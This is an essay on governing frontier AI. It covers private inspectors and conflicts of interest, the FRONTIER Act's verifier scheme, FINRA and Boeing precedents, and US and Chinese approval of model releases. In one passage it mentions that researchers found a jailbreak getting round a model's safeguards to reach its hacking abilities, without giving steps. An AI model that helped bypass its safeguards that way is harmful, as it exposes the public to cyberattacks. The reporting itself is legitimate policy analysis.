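The House passed the bill 249 to 176, and Trump has said he will sign it. HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* quotes an oil-industry official who blames a broken process for reviews now in their second decade, and a community leader in Texas who blames companies for acting slowly. NuScale's experience suggests that both the process and the companies can cause delays.

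| | Medicines | Reactors | Environmental reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the regime that critics called slow | 1962 | 1975, when the NRC opened | 1970 |
| First general deadline with real pressure behind it | 1992 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Years between them | 30 | 50 | 56 |
| Who pushed for it | Patients, drug companies and the FDA | The president, with earlier reforms from Congress | Energy companies, unions and members of both parties |
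| Result so far | Reviews more than twice as fast within about ten years | Three construction permits in 2026 | None yet |

The choice of dates is debatable, because Congress and the agencies made smaller changes along the way. But even medicine, the fastest of the three, took 30 years, and it had the advantage of patients who could explain exactly what they were losing. Few people know that their electricity would have been cheaper if someone had built a reactor, so fewer people fought hard against the NRC's slowness.

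Frontier developers would probably need much less than 30 years to organise against a slow AI regulator, since they are few, rich and already lobbying. They would have less reason to complain about one that was too lenient. The FDA's history is encouraging, because Congress has corrected the agency for leniency as well as slowness. In 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx and several other drugs had left the market, Congress gave the FDA power to order new safety studies and label changes for drugs already on sale.

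Congress made that change in the same law that renewed the user fees. The fee law expires every five years, so legislators have to review the FDA regularly whether or not there has been a scandal. An AI licence with an expiry date would force the same review, but it would also give companies a regular chance to bargain for easier terms.

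## Can private inspectors and industry-funded bodies be trusted?

The FDA and the NRC charge the companies they oversee, but government employees review the applications and decide whether to approve them. Several plans for AI would hand much of this work to private bodies. Some would license competing firms or nonprofits as inspectors, while others would create a single organisation funded by developers and supervised by a federal agency.

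### Why the plans use private inspectors

The usual reason for relying on private inspectors is that the government can't hire enough people who understand the models. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, far more than Congress lets civil servants earn. Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems can't detect the risks of advanced models or judge the developers' safeguards, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

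Private bodies might also work faster, because they could change their tests without the long public procedure that federal agencies follow. Thomas adds that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but could not dismiss the board of a private body. Thomas admits that Congress could give an agency the same freedom over pay and procedure, but thinks it never would.

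Using private inspectors moves the risk of capture from the agency to the inspector but doesn't remove it. A developer that wants an easy test can win over the inspector instead, and it may be the inspector's biggest customer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspector has two clients, each of which will pay it $200 million over the next five years. If it fails a client's dangerous model, the client has a 30 percent chance of switching to another inspector, which costs the inspector $60 million on average. If it passes the model instead, officials have a 5 percent chance of finding out and cancelling its licence. It would then lose both clients, so passing the model costs it only $20 million on average.

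Some inspectors would be honest whatever their incentives, but a law shouldn't depend on that. The government could make honesty cheaper than dishonesty by raising the chance of detection above 15 percent. It could also stop clients from choosing their inspectors, so that inspectors would lose nothing by reporting honestly.

### The FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would divide developers into three tiers. The thresholds below come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

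| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an outside auditor every year |
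| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over the same period | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation for continuous assessment |

The two kinds of inspection apply only to developers that exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would therefore be exempt, however dangerous its models were. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

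The annual auditor would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework. The verification organisation would have the harder job of deciding whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a real chance of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether a model meets this standard, and a lenient one could pass almost any model by predicting large benefits.

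A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Applicants would have to explain their methods, show that their staff were qualified and prove their independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the verifier lost that independence, its methods became obsolete, or the models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the last case, a verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer had failed to carry out.

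Verifiers would report at least every six months, and the government would get each report at the same time as the developer, which usefully limits the developer's opportunity to bargain over the wording first. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk could not stop the model itself, but would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), a provisional suspension would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding of danger.

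Fathom, a group that advocates this model, argues that verifiers would be accountable for real-world outcomes because they could lose their licences.

The threat may be weaker than Fathom hopes. Each developer would choose its own verifier, and the bill doesn't require it to change verifiers after a set number of years. The bill forbids a developer and its annual auditor to have a financial interest in each other and bans payments that depend on the audit's result. It contains no such rules for verifiers, whose work matters more, and leaves their conflicts of interest to later regulations. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that break the verification rules, but none for verifiers.

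The office overseeing all this might also be weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's position in one line of its definitions, with no budget or special power to hire experts. An earlier draft of the bill would have authorised $100 million a year for three years for the Commerce Department's existing AI testing centre, and let it pay experts above the normal civil service scale.

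Besides supervising badly, a weak office could keep the duty to hire a verifier from ever taking effect. That duty would begin only a year after the Under Secretary first licensed a verifier with capacity to take on a client.

The bill would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan's rewrite would override only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. None of the changes they describe would affect who chooses the verifier.

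### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes a single standards body instead of competing inspectors. He models it on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which makes and enforces rules for American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI developers would provide most of the money, and the body would need enough to attract leading engineers and pay for large-scale testing.

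The body would classify a model as frontier by its scores on regularly updated tests of ability. These tests would catch a small but capable model that a computing threshold misses. But a body with industry representatives on its board would then decide which companies the rules covered. Thomas would leave that decision to the government supervisor, because established companies have an incentive to set the boundary in their own favor.

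Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. That second stage would be approval regulation, although supporters of the plan rarely call it a licence. David Sacks, an opponent of licensing, said that the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*

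Hassabis doesn't say when the second stage would start or who would decide that the tests were ready. A company that preferred the voluntary stage could prolong it by disputing the tests. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with volunteers, but said in a comment quoted by Kahn that the plan needed "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Amodei's plan differs most from Hassabis's on this point, since he wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios.

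The developers would also help to write the first tests, so they would know a good deal about them in advance. Hassabis wants the body to develop its own secret tests later, so that companies can't train their models to pass them.

Hassabis said in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that independent members should hold a majority on the watchdog's board and that he wanted it running by the end of the year. The Trump administration was considering a similar plan in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). In October, Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to recommend how to oversee AI. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that it has 120 days, which gives it until early February 2027.

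### What states have proposed

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, resembled Dean Ball's scheme, in which developers who volunteer for private certification get some protection from lawsuits. The state's attorney general would designate the certifiers, but developers could still choose a lenient one.

AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law mandates, and would let the public report misconduct to the agency. A public register would make it easier to spot auditors with bad records, but clients would still choose and pay their auditors.

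Trahan's office said the original FRONTIER Act aimed to override state laws including Illinois's frontier safety law, SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The states have less money for oversight than the federal government, but they could try different ways of choosing and paying auditors, and the original bill would have ended those experiments.

### FINRA's record

FINRA, which took its present form in 2007, is funded mainly by the brokers it oversees. The SEC must approve its rules, can change them, and hears appeals against its penalties. According to Thomas, FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. A similar body for AI would have precedents outside finance, since Congress has set up such bodies for electricity grids and horse racing.

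Critics say that FINRA is too gentle with the firms that fund it. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, as saying that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to follow the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. The lack of labels is weaker evidence of leniency than it looks, because the rule lets a firm avoid the label by cutting staff.

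In a broader study, *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) found that about 7 percent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct and that roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. FINRA had, to its credit, published the records the researchers used, but it had not kept the repeat offenders out of the business.

FINRA's clearest failure concerned Allen Stanford, who ran a fraud of about $7 billion. In 2009, a committee that FINRA set up to review its own performance reported that FINRA and its predecessor had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Examiners did not follow up the warnings properly, partly because they doubted they had authority over the certificates of deposit Stanford was selling.

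FINRA fell short of what an ideal regulator would have done, but the SEC did no better. Its examiners had suspected Stanford of fraud since 1997, earlier than FINRA, yet it did not sue him until 2009. An AI law that relied on two bodies would need to specify which of them had to act on a warning.

Steele (2026) concludes in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that an industry-funded body could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. FINRA has an experienced supervisor, the SEC, but an AI body might not. Thomas points out that the SEC lacks the technical knowledge and security clearances to judge tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He would build the supervisor around the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, but its director resigned in July after about three months.

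FINRA also has thousands of member firms, so it can risk upsetting one. If five developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would provide 20 percent of its budget. Thomas would reduce this dependence by charging companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. This would help, although some of the largest sellers, such as Google and Microsoft, also develop AI models or invest in companies that do.

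The Constitution may limit a private body's power. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage from the industry before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private AI body that banned a model might likewise have to wait for a government official to confirm the ban. If the model stayed on sale in the meantime, a slow review would expose the public to as much danger as a lenient inspection.

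### How Boeing's employees certified Boeing's plane

The FAA has long let aircraft manufacturers' staff do some of its inspection work, a practice known as delegated certification. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that taking all of this work back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Boeing paid the employees who did this work at the company, but they were supposed to represent the FAA's interests.

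The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor at a time. When that sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly forced the nose down, and two planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

The House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff investigated for 18 months and published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020. They blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and concealment, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

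Pressure from managers probably explains part of this. In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure. But the investigators also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. Private inspection and weak government oversight made each other worse, because officials who relied on Boeing's staff for information could not easily notice what those staff left out.

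Congress kept the system but changed it in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each employee who acts for it and give that person an adviser at the agency. Manufacturers may not interfere with these employees' work. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions about critical systems. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing had made interference less likely, but that its employees could still face retaliation.

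One of Thomas's proposals for AI resembles the Boeing arrangement. Each developer would appoint safety officers to sign off on its tests, and the private regulator might license these officers. A licence would give them something to lose if they lied, and a professional body to turn to if their employer pressured them. They would still depend on the developer for their salary and promotion, as Boeing's authorised employees did, so their signatures should not be the only check.

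### An experiment with pollution auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat can show how inspectors behave when somebody else pays them, which the history of FINRA and Boeing can't. Gujarat requires its most polluting factories to have an annual audit, and each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system on 473 factories, carried out with the state's regulator.

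About half of the factories, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a common pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust that damage lungs, when the true figure was 59 percent. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

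The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much their pollution normally varied) compared with factories under the old system. This was a moderate drop, and most of it came from the worst polluters. The drop matters because honest reports alone would not have made anyone healthier.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the factory hadn't chosen them. This is strong evidence that the problem was more the incentives than bad or incompetent auditors. The record of credit-rating agencies also fits this explanation. Banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies had to downgrade most of the securities they gave top marks in 2006.

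The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, so a government that copied only the random assignment might get a smaller effect. The regulator could punish factories that broke the limits, and a truthful report about a dangerous AI model would do less good if no official could act on it.

Pollution is also easier to check than AI. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with the auditor's. Two competent teams might get different results from the same AI model because they asked it different questions or gave it different tools. So if a recheck differed from an AI inspector's result, officials would find it harder to tell whether the inspector had been dishonest.

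### Who checks AI models in 2026

The table compares who chooses and pays the inspector under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | Who can check the inspector's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The regulator, but it rarely did |
| Gujarat, experiment | Chance | A common pool | Independent engineers, on a random sample |
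| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing | The FAA |
| FINRA | Nobody; brokers must belong | All member firms | The SEC |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer | The developer | The Commerce Department |
| Hassabis's plan | Nobody; there is one body | Mostly the industry | A federal agency |

The FRONTIER Act is closest to Gujarat's old system in how inspectors are chosen and paid, although its licensing rules are much stricter. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, which would allow rechecks like those in the experiment. But the bill doesn't require these rechecks, and an office without a budget might not order many.

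Congress hasn't passed the bill, so no verifier has a licence under it yet, and the pool of likely applicants is small. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its safety report listed only a handful of outside testers, including METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Developers have generally decided for themselves which outsiders to invite and how much to show them. Even an unpaid evaluator could therefore lose access to a developer's next model if its findings embarrass the company.

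METR has said it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. This policy protects it from some financial pressure but leaves it dependent on donors and the developers' cooperation. A national inspection system would also be hard to fund through donations.

Anthropic's paid evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has a more direct conflict of interest. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Besides its fee for the evaluation, Accenture therefore has reason to want Claude to sell well. The FRONTIER Act's ban on financial interests might rule out such a firm as an annual auditor, but the bill doesn't define a financial interest.

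An evaluator's access helps the public only if the evaluator can report bad news without losing the client. Anthropic has promised Accenture's embedded evaluators nearly the same access as its employees, so they may find problems that a visiting inspector would miss. But Boeing's authorised staff also had excellent access, and some of them knew about the failed simulator test.

Congress could keep private inspectors and still break the link between an inspector's report and its income. It could charge every very large developer a levy, have the Commerce Department assign verifiers and pay them from this common fund, and move each verifier to a different developer every few years. With so few qualified bodies, random assignment would not always be possible. If only two could test a model for biological weapons risks, a developer would soon get the same one again. Moving verifiers would also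 take time, since each would have to learn a new company's systems. Paying from a common fund would work even with only one verifier.

The government would still need some engineers of its own to repeat the tests, at salaries that Congress has so far been unwilling to pay, but far fewer than if it did all the inspections. If six developers each had two reports a year, rechecking one in four would mean three rechecks a year. In the invented example, if a recheck always exposed a false report, rechecking at that rate would raise the chance of catching a dishonest inspector from 5 percent to at least 25 percent. Honesty would then be more profitable for inspectors, even if developers still chose them.

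## How government approval of AI models has worked in the United States, China and the European Union

In June 2026 the American government kept several of the most capable AI models off the open market, although no American law requires a licence for them. It used informal approval, which means controlling a release by request, threat or a law written for another purpose, without published criteria. China has required approval for public chatbots since August 2023. The European Union has detailed rules for AI but lets developers release general-purpose models without approval.

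### A promise not to license

On 21 May, Trump had planned to sign an executive order on testing powerful AI models, after Anthropic's Mythos showed how well a model could hack. He called off the ceremony, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) links the change to reported calls from David Sacks and other industry leaders. The order he signed on 2 June was narrower than the draft, according to *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

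Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave security agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers could then voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, which officials would help choose. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licence.

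The promise was limited because the order left every agency's existing powers intact and gave nobody a right to enforce it in court. A department with another legal power over AI models could still use that power.

### Eighteen days without Fable

The Commerce Department did so ten days later. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, offered to selected partners who defend computer systems. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

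Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls this the first known use of export controls of this kind.

Officials gave their reasons informally. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government feared that the public could use it to access Mythos's hacking abilities. An official also told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks.

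Anthropic thought the danger was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic later tested the technique on other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable ones found the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code exploiting one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

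These are the company's own results, and it had a great deal of money at stake. But if they are right, the ban did very little to reduce people's ability to hack, because anyone could get the same help from a model still on sale. The government has not published an analysis that would settle the matter.

Amazon's role also raises a possible conflict of interest, because it is one of Anthropic's largest investors but also develops its own models. Truckers once kept rivals off their routes by objecting to their applications, and a regulator that recalls a model after one company's report gives companies a similar way to block competitors. There is no evidence that Amazon was trying to hurt Anthropic. A good regulator would want to hear about jailbreaks from anyone who found them, but would check each report before acting.

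On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). He also wrote on social media that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

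Anthropic had to make concessions. It added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes Lutnick's letter, in which he wrote that the company had also agreed to work with the government on releases of "future models". The dispute over one jailbreak therefore gave officials a say in later releases.

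Anthropic also promised the government computing power for testing, staff to work beside government evaluators, and evaluations that officials could apply to the whole industry. The government badly needed this help, but it will now use Anthropic's tools to judge Anthropic's competitors. This is one of the ways critics expect licensing to favour the leading companies.

### Twelve days for GPT-5.6

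Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Lutnick also wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

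OpenAI confirmed in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was releasing the model to a small group first at the government's request. About 20 companies got access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer. Altman wrote that he did not object to extensive testing, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

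The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July. Officials had been looking at it for about six weeks, starting when OpenAI began showing it to them a month before the preview.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The Commerce Secretary | Two White House offices, with the Commerce Secretary involved |
| Method | Export-control order with criminal penalties | Request |
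| Reason | None in the letter; officials later cited a jailbreak | "Mythos-like" hacking ability |
| Published criteria | None | None |
| Length of the restriction | 18 days; 14 for some American users of Mythos | 12 days |
| Appeal | Within the Commerce Department, with little access to the courts | None, because there was no order |

Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review. A company can still sue on constitutional grounds or appeal within the Commerce Department, though the restriction normally stays in force during the appeal. Negotiating was Anthropic's quickest way back to the market.

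### Rules that the public can't read

The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in early August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still secret. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration then declined to release the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

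Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a list of the hacking tests would help developers train their models to pass them and might also help attackers. But that does not explain why the public can't learn which models the framework covers or who may see it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also asks whether the framework stops a developer from sharing a model with a foreign government, which matters to allies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already noted that the June order neither defined a covered frontier model nor provided new money.

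On 29 September six developers signed the White House accord, promising to monitor their models, hire outside auditors and set up independent board committees. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president presented the accord as working with companies instead of regulating them. Trump's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, will carry out the accord and may also let the companies form a self-regulatory organisation, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

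The accord had no deadlines until this month. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company would also aim to have a committee of its board review compliance by the end of January. None of this requires companies to get permission to release a model. But Emil Michael, vice chair of the task force, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate".

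Control has also moved closer to the president. The Commerce Department's testing centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be independent, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The Justice Department announced an AI task force the same month. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate prosecutions and write guidance on judging companies' compliance, so prosecutors may publish criteria before the people who test the models do.

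### Four readings of the American record

Adam Conner also wrote *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The paper treats these steps as a licensing regime without a statute. Its main concern is favouritism, since a president could approve one company's model and hold back its rival's, or give his own party early access before an election. Conner accepts, though, that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

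Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also argues that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight. But it calls the June ban the worst version of licensing, because officials acted after the release and without a formal test or an agreed threshold. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over military contracts, so outsiders could not tell whether it was acting out of concern for safety or out of a grudge.

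The administration's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later makes a grudge against Anthropic less likely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI got a request rather than an order like Anthropic's, but it had cooperated from the start, while Anthropic had refused to pause, so even an administration with no grudge might have treated them differently.

Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the officials in charge. He thought the officials' security concerns were legitimate but doubted they had the expertise to write a good standard. He pointed out that a developer recovers much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If a model leads for seven weeks, as in the earlier example, an 18-day ban takes up more than a third of that lead. The essay carries a notice that it does not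 represent the views of OpenAI, whose model was restricted when Ball wrote it.

Ball wrongly predicted that the government would refuse every broad release until it had a safety standard. It approved Fable within days and GPT-5.6 soon afterwards, weeks before it finished the framework. But the companies got their approvals by negotiating with officials rather than by meeting a standard, which supports his main complaint.

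The Cato Institute is more suspicious of the power itself. It argues that a president who can remove a model without publishing reasons could punish a company for being "too woke", and that the threat of sanctions may force companies into nominally voluntary agreements. Its claim that companies cannot turn to the courts is overstated, because Anthropic was already in court over the Defense Department's attempt to label it a supply-chain risk. But a lawsuit over a secret decision is much harder to win, and a company may not want to sue the officials who will review its next model.

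All four object to the lack of criteria, but they differ on how far a law should go. Cato would only limit the government, while the others would also give it a clearer power to act.

### A failure of licensing, or of having no licence?

The lack of a law explains the worst features of the American record. A statute could have required a written reason, a named decision-maker, a public threshold and a prompt hearing, and could have stopped officials from choosing OpenAI's customers. Anthropic had asked for a power to block unsafe releases under a statutory process, so it objected to the procedure.

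In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) borrow the term "presidential regulation" from the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman. It means regulation that depends on the president's powers and bargains instead of a statute or ordinary agency rules, which makes it less transparent, accountable and stable. A developer that reached an understanding with Trump's officials has no assurance that they, or the next president's officials, will honour it.

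Even a good statute would leave some of these problems unsolved. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and there was no agreed scale for measuring it. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before the release, but the recall still came three days later. A licensing agency would have had to rely on the same poor science, and a nervous president could have pressured it too.

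A statute might also have been slower, because the procedures that would have protected Anthropic from a hasty decision take time. Lutnick could lift the ban in 18 days partly because he did not have to hold a hearing, consult the public or explain himself. The best answer is probably a short emergency power that expires unless officials publish their evidence, since a company with a strong case would know when the restriction would end.

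The evidence on industry capture is mixed. Industry leaders' objections in May seem to have led to the weaker order that Trump signed on 2 June, and Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Mark Zuckerberg told Trump a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. But companies found it harder to influence frightened officials than the order's text, and the government banned a leading company's best product ten days after the order was signed.

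### China's approval before release

Chinese companies know that they need government permission to offer a chatbot to the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. Research and internal use are exempt. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities, and officials apply this requirement to practically every public chatbot.

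The Chinese word for the procedure means "filing", which suggests a form that officials merely receive. In practice they can refuse, so it is a licence in the sense used here. The process usually has these steps:

1. The company tests its training data and its model, and writes a security report.
2. It sends the report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), with its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of banned keywords and its test questions.
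3. Provincial officials check the papers, question the model themselves and ask for changes.
4. The national CAC reviews the application and may run more tests.
5. If it is satisfied, the company gets a filing number, which it must display.

A technical document published by the national cybersecurity standards committee in early 2024 set unusually exact pass marks. A company needed at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse. It could refuse no more than 5 percent of a separate set it ought to answer, which included questions about China's political system, history and culture. The 5 percent limit stopped a company from passing with a model that avoided every sensitive subject. A national standard with similar tests replaced the document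 in November 2025.

A company can count how often its model refuses to answer, but it has to guess which answers about politics an official will accept, and may find out only when the official rejects one.

Approvals began slowly and then came much faster, according to the CAC's notices:

| Date | Services approved in total |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 |
| End of 2024 | 302 |
| June 2025 | 439 |
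| November 2025 | More than 600 |

Lawyers who handle applications in China usually tell clients to expect several months. Officials have 30 working days to process an algorithm filing once the papers are complete, but the security assessment has no comparable public deadline. Baidu's chatbot Ernie, among the first to be approved, opened to everyone on 31 August 2023, five and a half months after Baidu showed it to invited users. Much of that wait came before the generative AI rules took effect, so it is a poor guide to later cases.

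China's record suggests that an approval requirement need not limit the market to a few companies. Hundreds of services have passed, including those of DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023 and soon competed with much larger firms. An app that uses an approved model can often go through a simpler local registration. That helps small companies, but it also gives them a reason to buy from an approved developer instead of training their own model. There is no public count of companies that gave up or never applied, so it is unclear how many the process kept out.

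Foreign companies have found entry harder. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had stalled an application by Apple and Alibaba to offer AI features on iPhones in China, and its sources blamed the trade dispute with Washington. If the sources were right, the delay had nothing to do with the safety of the product. A company in that position can in theory appeal, but it needs the goodwill of the officials it would be challenging.

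The filing system's effect on what chatbots say is clearer. The law requires services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese chatbots commonly avoid or deflect questions about subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. In September 2025 the American testing centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The centre may be biased, since it belongs to a rival government. China also censored the internet long before it approved chatbots, so the filing system isn't the only cause, but it does let officials check a model's answers on political subjects before anyone can use it.

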